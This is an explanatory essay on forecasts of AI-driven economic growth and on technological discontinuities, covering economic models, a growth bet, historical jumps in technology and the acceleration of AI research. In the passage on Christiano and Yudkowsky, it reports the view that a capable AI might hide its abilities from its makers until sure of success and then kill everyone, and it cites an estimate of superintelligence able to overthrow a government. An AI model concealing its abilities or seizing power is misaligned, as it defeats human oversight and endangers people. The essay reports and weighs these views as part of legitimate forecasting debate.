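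Weak links are the more serious obstacle to that argument, because the machine-building loop depends on mines, power stations and construction sites as well as laboratories. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up paying for capital and how much for labour, across the whole supply chain. Capital's share would be 100 percent if machines made electronics without any human help, but in mid-2026 it was flat or slightly falling.

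## Whether fast AI progress will raise growth in the 2030s

In most models of automation, growth explodes once machines can do nearly everything, but the models don't establish how soon that might happen. Until recently, most people who expected little economic growth from AI also expected little of the technology itself. By 2026, some economists accepted that AI was improving extremely fast but still doubted that it would bring double-digit growth before about 2040. Growth that fast would be an early stage of a singularity in the sense of runaway growth.

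### Forecasts from almost nothing to 30 percent a year

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected fourteen estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, most of them for about the next decade. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

Some of the estimates are for output per worker and others for total factor productivity, and the two highest are total growth rates, not additions to the usual 2 or 3 percent. The estimates are so far apart that these differences in measurement hardly matter.

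Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the lowest estimate, 0.07 percentage points a year, in 2024. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is a little over half of their total cost. Productivity would then rise by about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

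The two high estimates assume much more capable machines. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would be able to do every task within twenty years, and growth in their model reached 18 percent a year. The research group Epoch AI modelled a world that invests more than a tenth of its output in computing. In its *AI and explosive growth redux*, annual growth can pass 20 percent when AI has automated 30 percent of useful tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, did not expect US growth to average 30 percent a year over the next ten years. He thought such growth would take longer to arrive, and that the model might be wrong.

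*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the spread in growth forecasts to different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. AI researchers expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task, while most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only what recent models could do. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart in which Cunningham sorts the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists".

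Some insiders expect very high growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade.

### Levels before growth rates

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", although they believe that the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. They advise people to ask first how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time would strike most people as a great deal, but it requires only 4.7 percent annual growth, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

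| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Amodei's range would make Americans between four and eight times as rich by 2041, and Aschenbrenner's rate would make them about fifty times as rich. Moll and Imas also cite Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and they read this as growth of 100 percent a year. That seems uncharitable, because the phrase doesn't specify a period for each doubling, and two doublings in a decade would need growth of about 15 percent a year.

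The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which slow growth has shaped. Few Americans in 1820 would have guessed that income per person would be nearly thirty times as high two centuries later, yet growth averaging 1.7 percent a year was enough to produce that increase.

Growth also can't jump from 2 to 4.7 percent overnight. If it rose steadily from 2 percent, it would have to reach about 7 percent by the end of fifteen years for the economy to double in that time. Moll and Imas make the general point that a slow start requires faster growth later. Their baseline is 4 to 5 percent growth over the next ten to fifteen years, which they call massive but decline to call a forecast. That baseline could therefore include some years well above 5 percent.

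They don't claim that economic theory rules out explosive growth, which a standard undergraduate growth model produces with ordinary-looking numbers. They question how quickly this could happen outside the model, and point out that even Anthropic's economists reach double-digit growth only in their most extreme scenario.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the United States economy up to 2030, built at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model divides all work into single performances of tasks, such as reviewing one contract. Its results depend mostly on the share of work that AI can affect, the share of that work for which people actually use AI, and how much more productive AI makes it. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios.

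| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth per year | under 2.5% | about 4% | 15% |
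| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI does a similar share of work at a similar gain, but reaches that point in under four years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which includes management, sales and office jobs. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with what it would be without AI, pay is 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs, such as construction and electrical work.

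The Anthropic and Epoch models both produce double-digit growth when AI does about 30 percent of all work. Someone who accepts either model but doubts that such growth will come soon must also doubt that AI will do that much work soon.

Most of the 15 percent growth rate comes from fitting a large one-off gain into a few years. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, which accounts for 62 percent of employment. If AI did all of that work, with the extreme scenario's gain on each task, productivity would be very roughly 65 percent higher than without AI, compared with about 27 percent higher in 2030. At the scenario's pace, productivity would rise from the 2030 level to the higher one in about two years. After that, growth would slow unless AI kept getting better at each task or robots took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robots out,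 so their extreme scenario doesn't support a forecast of 15 percent growth throughout the 2030s.

Automated research raises output per worker by well under 1 percent in all three scenarios, because physical tasks still slow research and because a one-off increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas only slowly. But the model cannot produce a singularity, because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. For the same reason, Korinek and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower bound. Korinek also worked on Davidson's simulation, in which automated research did lead to a singularity.

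In August 2026 the team asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities, use and effects, and fed the answers into the model. Using typical answers, the model projected an economy about 10 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, slightly above the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. Presumably few respondents had a growth rate in mind, so the survey mostly shows that fairly ordinary expectations about AI imply a large economic effect.

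Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who reviewed the model disagreed about it. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

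According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

1. AI automates work fast and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of shifting to goods that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents driven by AI do not destroy economic value.
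5. AI automates research, and technology itself grows explosively.

A list like this can make any outcome look improbable. If five independent conditions each have a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 17 percent. But these five are not independent, since AI that could automate most office work would probably also be good at research. They are also not all necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent although research speeds up very little, so the economy could grow that fast without the fifth condition, at least for a short time.

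Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor described AI as a "normal technology" that spreads through society about as fast as earlier technologies did.

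Early adoption figures fit this view. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and most of those used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect.

Earlier technologies suggest a long delay, but when it would end depends on which breakthrough one counts from. In Cunningham's collection, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and Goldman Sachs estimates that productivity booms start about twenty years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. The boom would then begin around 2032 if the breakthrough was the 2012 advance in neural networks, or in the 2040s if it was the release of ChatGPT in 2022. AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because firms had to rebuild their factories around motors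 but can get software over their existing connections. Even the extreme scenario, which assumes that people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect by 2030, implies slower adoption than language models have recently seen.

The second condition comes from the weak-link problem. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Charles Jones describes two possible futures for the next 25 to 30 years, one in which AI greatly speeds up growth and one in which growth continues as usual. He expects something in between. If AI eventually removes almost every weak link, he thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, people would be 3.4 times as rich after 25 years, compared with 1.6 times at the usual 2 percent.

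Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's article that AI will have a modest effect on growth in the medium term, even if its capabilities keep growing very rapidly. Jones writes that nobody knows where automating intelligence will lead and that much of his account will probably prove wrong. The article was already in proof when Anthropic approached him about a job, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026.

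People who work with computers may underestimate how slowly everything else changes. The Australian economist John Quiggin makes this point in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reuses his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book on the singularity. He could download whole shelves of books in minutes, but the review copy took six weeks to reach him from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Americans were also spending more time in their cars on errands and commuting than a generation earlier. Moll and Imas suspect that forecasters inside the AI industry make the same mistake by extrapolating from their immediate surroundings.

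Quiggin's examples show that one industry can advance quickly for decades without speeding up progress in others, as we would expect if weak links limit growth. But these examples, like the low elasticities in past data, come from an economy that still needed people for most tasks.

Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, argued that a mass-market economy must decline as automation spreads, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. Imas quotes him on this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) objects that Anthropic's model calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it.

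In the model's extreme scenario, workers earn about $20 trillion in 2030, almost the same as they would without AI, while owners of capital receive about $24 trillion instead of $13 trillion. Sales would hold up only if those owners spent or invested nearly all of the extra $11 trillion a year. They might, since data centres and power stations need funding, but Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) warns that high returns on AI could draw money away from ordinary companies and make it more expensive for them to borrow.

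Cyber incidents seem less likely to hold growth down for long. An attack that cut output by 5 percent would set an economy growing at 5 percent a year back by about one year. To keep growth low for a decade, the damage would have to keep rising, or people would have to become wary enough to stop using AI for important work.

Slow adoption and spending on work that still needs people are therefore the best reasons to expect less than double-digit growth. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* supports Moll and Imas. Economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, and even in that scenario, experts expected growth of only about 4 percent a year.

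### A bet through 2033

Moll staked $40,000 on his view in August 2026. He and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 between them, against a total of $60,000 from Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho lose if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a year at any time before the end of 2033. Otherwise they win.

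Two clauses keep either side from winning on a technicality. Growth counts only if output rises 15 percent above its previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not qualify. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent, so MacAskill could accept the bet while thinking he would probably lose. But money would be worth less to the winners in a country growing that fast, which is a reason for bettors on that side to accept only if they think the chance is well above 20 percent.

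The bet is also narrower than the article. Moll would still win the bet if growth reached 12 percent a year, though that would refute his and Imas's prediction, and a growth explosion in 2036 would come too late to count. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent. If the population grew by a third of a percent in the same year, output per person would rise by about 14.6 percent, just short of the threshold.

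### What the figures can show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1 percent forecasters had expected, according to Huxiu. Productivity growth still counted as neutral in July in the tracker at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, thinks productivity data will show no boom until companies use AI to build new things instead of cutting costs.

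On the day the growth figure came out, the investor Cathie Wood predicted that AI would probably push US growth into double digits. She pointed out that the use of AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, had risen 25-fold in a year. But GDP measures the value of what people produce, not how heavily they use a technology. In the telecoms boom around 2000, American companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre that sat unused for years.

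Wood's firm, ARK Invest, assumes that productivity will grow by 5 to 7 percent a year and the labour force by about 1 percent. Together, these give annual economic growth of 6 to 8 percent after inflation, which would be extraordinary but still below 10 percent.

The weak figures don't show that AI has failed. If AI did about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, and made that work 35 to 57 percent more productive, it would have raised national productivity by only about half a percent in total. Spread over two or three years, that gain would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in growth. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth even by 2030, which is smaller than the forecast error for that one quarter.

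Building data centres could also raise GDP growth while construction lasts, whether or not anyone later uses the computers for something valuable. Output per worker across many industries is therefore a better sign of AI's effect on the economy than total growth.

Anthropic's scenarios start from the same point in 2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, so today's data fit all of them. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how much they gain from it. Growth data will probably take longer to interpret, and a recession or financial shock could hide AI's early effects. If the US economy is still growing at about 2 percent in 2030, the extreme scenario will have been wrong, but 4 or 5 percent growth in the mid-2030s will still be possible.

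### What GDP leaves out

Growth in GDP is the right test of a claim about runaway growth, but AI could change the world, sometimes for the better, in ways that hardly show up in GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that the use of AI at home lies largely outside GDP. If someone gets free advice from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer, GDP may fall even though the person is better off. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits. A major scientific discovery also adds little to GDP beyond the cost of the research until someone turns it into a product.

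GDP also does not measure who controls the economy. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, more than half of all income goes to the owners of capital, and GDP would be the same whether those owners were millions of people or a few companies. GDP does not measure safety either. Repairs after a cyberattack count as output, and a growing chance of catastrophe does not affect GDP until the damage happens.

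O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that rich countries should give up growth as a goal. They expect explosive growth to be disastrous for the environment, because people tend to respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. This worry is reasonable for an economy fifty times its present size. They are less convincing when they claim that AI developed in such an economy would learn to pursue exponential growth, since developers don't train AI systems to maximise national output.

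If US growth stays near 2 percent through the 2030s, forecasts of 30 percent growth will have been wrong. Bostrom's case for machine superintelligence could still be right, because it never relied on economic growth.

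## How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

A technology can jump far ahead of its past trend without changing economic growth, so slow growth in output does not rule out a singularity in the sense of a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such jumps, mainly to learn how likely AI was to make one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, including the height of buildings and the strength of explosives.

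### Years ahead of the trend

For each new record, AI Impacts extended a straight line or an exponential curve through the earlier records and calculated how many more years the old trend would have taken to reach it. A jump of at least ten years counted as a discontinuity, and one of more than a hundred years counted as a large discontinuity. Grace also called a discontinuity "robust" if she judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

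Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate makes it possible to compare technologies as different as pyramids and telegraphs, but the number of years depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the best rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, rated about 4,500, an enormous jump on either a straight line or an exponential curve. If the old trend was a straight line, it gained 1.5 points in a thousand years and would have taken about three million years to reach 4,500. If it was exponential, it doubled every 500 years and would have taken about 5,600 years.

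The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, is a less secure case. It seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead, and found the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for four decades.

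### The ten largest jumps

Ten events caused large, robust discontinuities.

| Event | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About five times the previous heaviest |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time for a short message to cross the Atlantic | Over a week to a few hours |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | Far faster than the first cable |
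| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | About 1 to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Far beyond an uneven earlier record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 2 to 4,500 times TNT |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours to 24 minutes |
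| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to over 90 kelvin |

Another five events caused robust jumps equal to ten to a hundred years' progress, and 48 caused jumps that were harder to distinguish from noise. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Trends averaged one such jump per thousand years, so someone following a hundred similar trends would see one about every ten years. Large jumps contributed about 14 percent of total progress, and the rest came in smaller steps.

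These rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts had offered bounties for examples of discontinuous progress, so its list favours technologies that people already suspected had jumped. Grace treats the one-third figure as an upper bound at best. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Much of the data is unreliable, although Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

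Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend depends at least as much on the measure as on the technology. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in cost-effectiveness, because early nuclear explosions were not clearly cheaper than the same amount of conventional explosive. The jump in power for weight still mattered in war, because it meant one aircraft could destroy a city.

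The Paris Gun is a purer example of a jump in something that hardly mattered. German forces used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, which required sending the shells extremely high. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit only targets the size of a city. It was meant mainly to frighten people. An army could perhaps have built one earlier if it had wanted to.

Across the study, features of individual products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Some famous inventions caused no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States were already falling quickly when penicillin came into wide use. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short trend in image recognition. Computer chess improved so smoothly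 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. These last two results are mildly reassuring about AI, but the study included no other AI trends.

A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. In 15 trends the pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose to about 125 kelvin within about a year. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders more than doubled the record height in about a century, but the new record then stood for nearly four thousand years. A jump is therefore some reason to expect faster progress, but it gives little idea of how long that progress will last.

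### Smooth trends that cross a threshold

The first transatlantic flight looks like a jump because aircraft had to fly about 1,600 miles before their speed could count toward the record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. By the time aircraft could cross the Atlantic, sixteen years later, they were also much faster, and all of that improvement appeared in the record at once.

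An intercontinental missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so its speed determines how far it goes. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic had to travel at about 7,000 knots, a speed hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by ships and aircraft. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and the forecaster only had to ask what would happen once rockets were fast enough to reach another continent.

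A measure can therefore make a large jump even when everything that caused the jump improved steadily. Forecasters need to watch abilities that are still too weak to matter, as well as the measure they care about. This doesn't work for every case, and nuclear weapons are an exception. Physicists recognised that they were possible only when building them was already worth a massive effort, and the bombs used a form of energy that no earlier explosive had used.

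### Smooth in effort, abrupt by the calendar

Continuous progress can be fast. Suppose an AI system's score on some test rises by ten points every time research effort doubles. If effort doubles once a year, the score rises by ten points a year. If AI systems then take over much of the research and effort starts doubling every month, the score rises by 120 points a year. The score still follows a straight line when plotted against doublings of effort, but it turns sharply upwards when plotted against the date.

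Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses this distinction. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. They place no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. They also find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, so they prepare for possible explosive progress.

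Continuity matters to Shah and colleagues because it lets developers test safety methods on one generation of systems and find mistaken assumptions before the next generation is much more capable. Developers then don't have to prepare for arbitrarily powerful machines all at once. But this works only if they have time to use what they learn from each generation. If new generations arrived every week, a three-month test would be out of date before it ended. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI might have to do more of the safety work itself.

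Their assumption also covers only general ability, so AI could still jump ahead on a particular task. The assumption would clearly be wrong if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman described fast change as something people would barely feel. He wrote that the takeoff had already begun and that people soon treat each new wonder as routine. He also noted that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is true from every point on the curve, which is why its "knee" keeps moving. But how gentle change feels is poor evidence of whether its growth rate is rising. People can adapt to a technology while its growth rate rises, and they can be astonished by machines that have improved at a constant pace.

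### Christiano's four-year test

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" proposed a way to distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The order matters because output also doubles over almost any four years that include a one-year doubling.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly six times the average of the 2010s. The definition allows such fast growth that even an economy heading towards a finite-time singularity can count as having a slow takeoff. On the simplest hyperbola, with *k* = 1, output doubles whenever the time left before the date when output becomes infinite falls by half. Output therefore doubles between eight and four years before that date, but the first doubling within a single year does not start until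 two years before it.

Christiano argues that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would still be very powerful. Companies would use it, growth would rise, and the world would be in upheaval before anyone built the stronger system. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that change can still be discontinuous, because a precursor can have nearly all of the technology and almost none of the effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which was nearly critical an hour before it went critical but still far from useful.

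Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI crossed some threshold and killed everyone within moments. He thought regulation and reluctance would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy. Designing vaccines faster, for example, does little good when approval takes most of the time. This resembles the economists' argument about weak links, but Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently capable AI could bypass the obstacles. It might also hide its abilities until it was sure of success, so its makers would see no gradual build-up.

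The two also disagreed about what evolution shows. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but could not get even part of the way to the Moon, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that technologies often change abruptly in respects nobody is working on, but AI companies will be working directly on usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly.

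Grace's results give Christiano some support, since incidental features jumped more often than measures closer to a technology's purpose. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because their builders were aiming directly at explosive power and it still jumped more than two-thousandfold. A chain reaction needs a critical mass, which is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky had in mind. The historical record therefore makes a smooth rise in usefulness the better starting guess, though a sudden rise is still possible.

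Christiano and Yudkowsky make different predictions about the period before any takeoff is complete. Christiano expects several years of growth near 19 percent while people are still around to measure it. He would be wrong if output doubled in one year without that warning. Yudkowsky expects economic statistics to look ordinary until the end, so four years of growth near 19 percent would refute him. Someone who expects no takeoff at all would also predict ordinary growth, so today's figures cannot be used to distinguish that view from Yudkowsky's.

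By November 2026, Christiano himself gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). If that happened, superintelligence would arrive before any four-year doubling of world output, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had described. It would not strictly fail the test, because the economy could still take four years to double afterwards.

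### A third of the famous problems in six months

Progress on open problems in mathematics sped up abruptly in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. At the average rate of those 34 years, 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years, so the count is at least 33 years ahead of its trend on AI Impacts' scale, although the solutions came over several months rather than in one step.

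The AI ability behind the count need not have jumped. A few years earlier, the leading models could not reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school pupils, and on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models at Anthropic, settled the Riemann hypothesis. An open problem is one that people have tried and failed to solve, so a model can improve for years without solving any. Once it passes the best mathematicians in some respect, it becomes able to solve many of them at about the same time.

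Cheap computing makes the change look even sharper, because as soon as a company has one model that is good enough, it can attempt thousands of hard problems in parallel, which no mathematician could do. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released 372 results on one day in October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of these were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. They estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

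The mathematics count is therefore best read as a steep trend crossing a threshold. A jump in the underlying ability is also possible, because the count doesn't measure how close earlier models came to solving the problems. The count must also level off soon, however able the models become, because the remaining 68 problems would last only a little over a year at the pace of those six months.

djbinder describes most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented by the change. It had few immediate effects outside mathematics. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas. A large advance in ability has thus left economic output on its old path. Yudkowsky's view allows for this. The economists' view does too, because proofs are only one of many things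 production needs.

### A faster pace of AI research

Evidence about AI research points to a steeper trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI had sped up the company's work. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the strongest evidence at Anthropic's request, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

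A rate of 1.9 means that one year brings nearly two years of progress at the old pace, which puts the technology about one year ahead of its trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a discontinuity, because its minimum was ten years. But this method compares a technology only with its own past and doesn't measure how much the advance matters, and a year of recent AI progress is much more than a year of progress in steamships.

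Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI. If so, progress was smoother when plotted against research effort, including AI's work, than against computing power. Anyone who assumes that progress is roughly continuous would need to measure both research effort and computing power.

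The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Roughly, it credited AI with 80 percent of a 0.9 increase over the normal pace, or about 0.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. A result can greatly surprise forecasters without being a jump ahead of the trend, because they may have expected the trend to be less steep.

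Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. One of their forecasts extends the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line. Without further acceleration, research taste reaches the required level by the end of 2027. This forecast describes a smooth trend crossing a threshold, as when a rocket becomes fast enough to cross an ocean.

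This method is risky because the threshold date depends on a slope measured over about a year. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. When the AI Futures Project kept only the runs of its larger model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median date was February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match an estimate of 1.2 for May, because this ruled out many of the fastest-growing runs.

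Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own formal threshold of twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Crossing it would trigger a label in a company policy but need not cause any abrupt change. Whether the speed-up compounds is more important. If it does, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

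Ege Erdil, who led Epoch AI's growth model and now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will run that far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), he gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put that chance above 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed supply of computers or will be stopped early by diminishing returns.

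Neither probability is evidence that a jump has happened. Erdil considers a very steep stretch of progress, perhaps ten years' worth in six months, unlikely. It would put AI nine and a half years ahead of its old trend, just below AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity. The progress would be abrupt over calendar time and, with the number of computers fixed, relative to computing power as well. It could still be smooth relative to research effort if the AI systems doing the research improved step by step.

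## How trend forecasts are made and how they have done

The AI Futures Project extended a straight line to estimate when its superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and most forecasts of AI's near future include such a line. People who extend a trend assume that no singularity, in the sense of a sudden jump, will interrupt it during the years they forecast. The forecaster chooses a quantity, plots it on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line, works out a margin of error, checks whether the slope has changed, and decides how far ahead to forecast. Forecasters go wrong mostly in choosing what to measure and which years to fit, and rarely in the arithmetic.

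### Measuring AI in human time

AI progress is hard to plot because models reach top scores on each test within a year or two, and scores from different tests can't be joined into one line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead rates tasks by how long they take a person, which puts a ten-second question and a ten-hour debugging job on the same scale.

METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

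A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success on individual two-hour tasks can be far from even. On an earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison are new to each task, so they are slower than someone who already knows the project.

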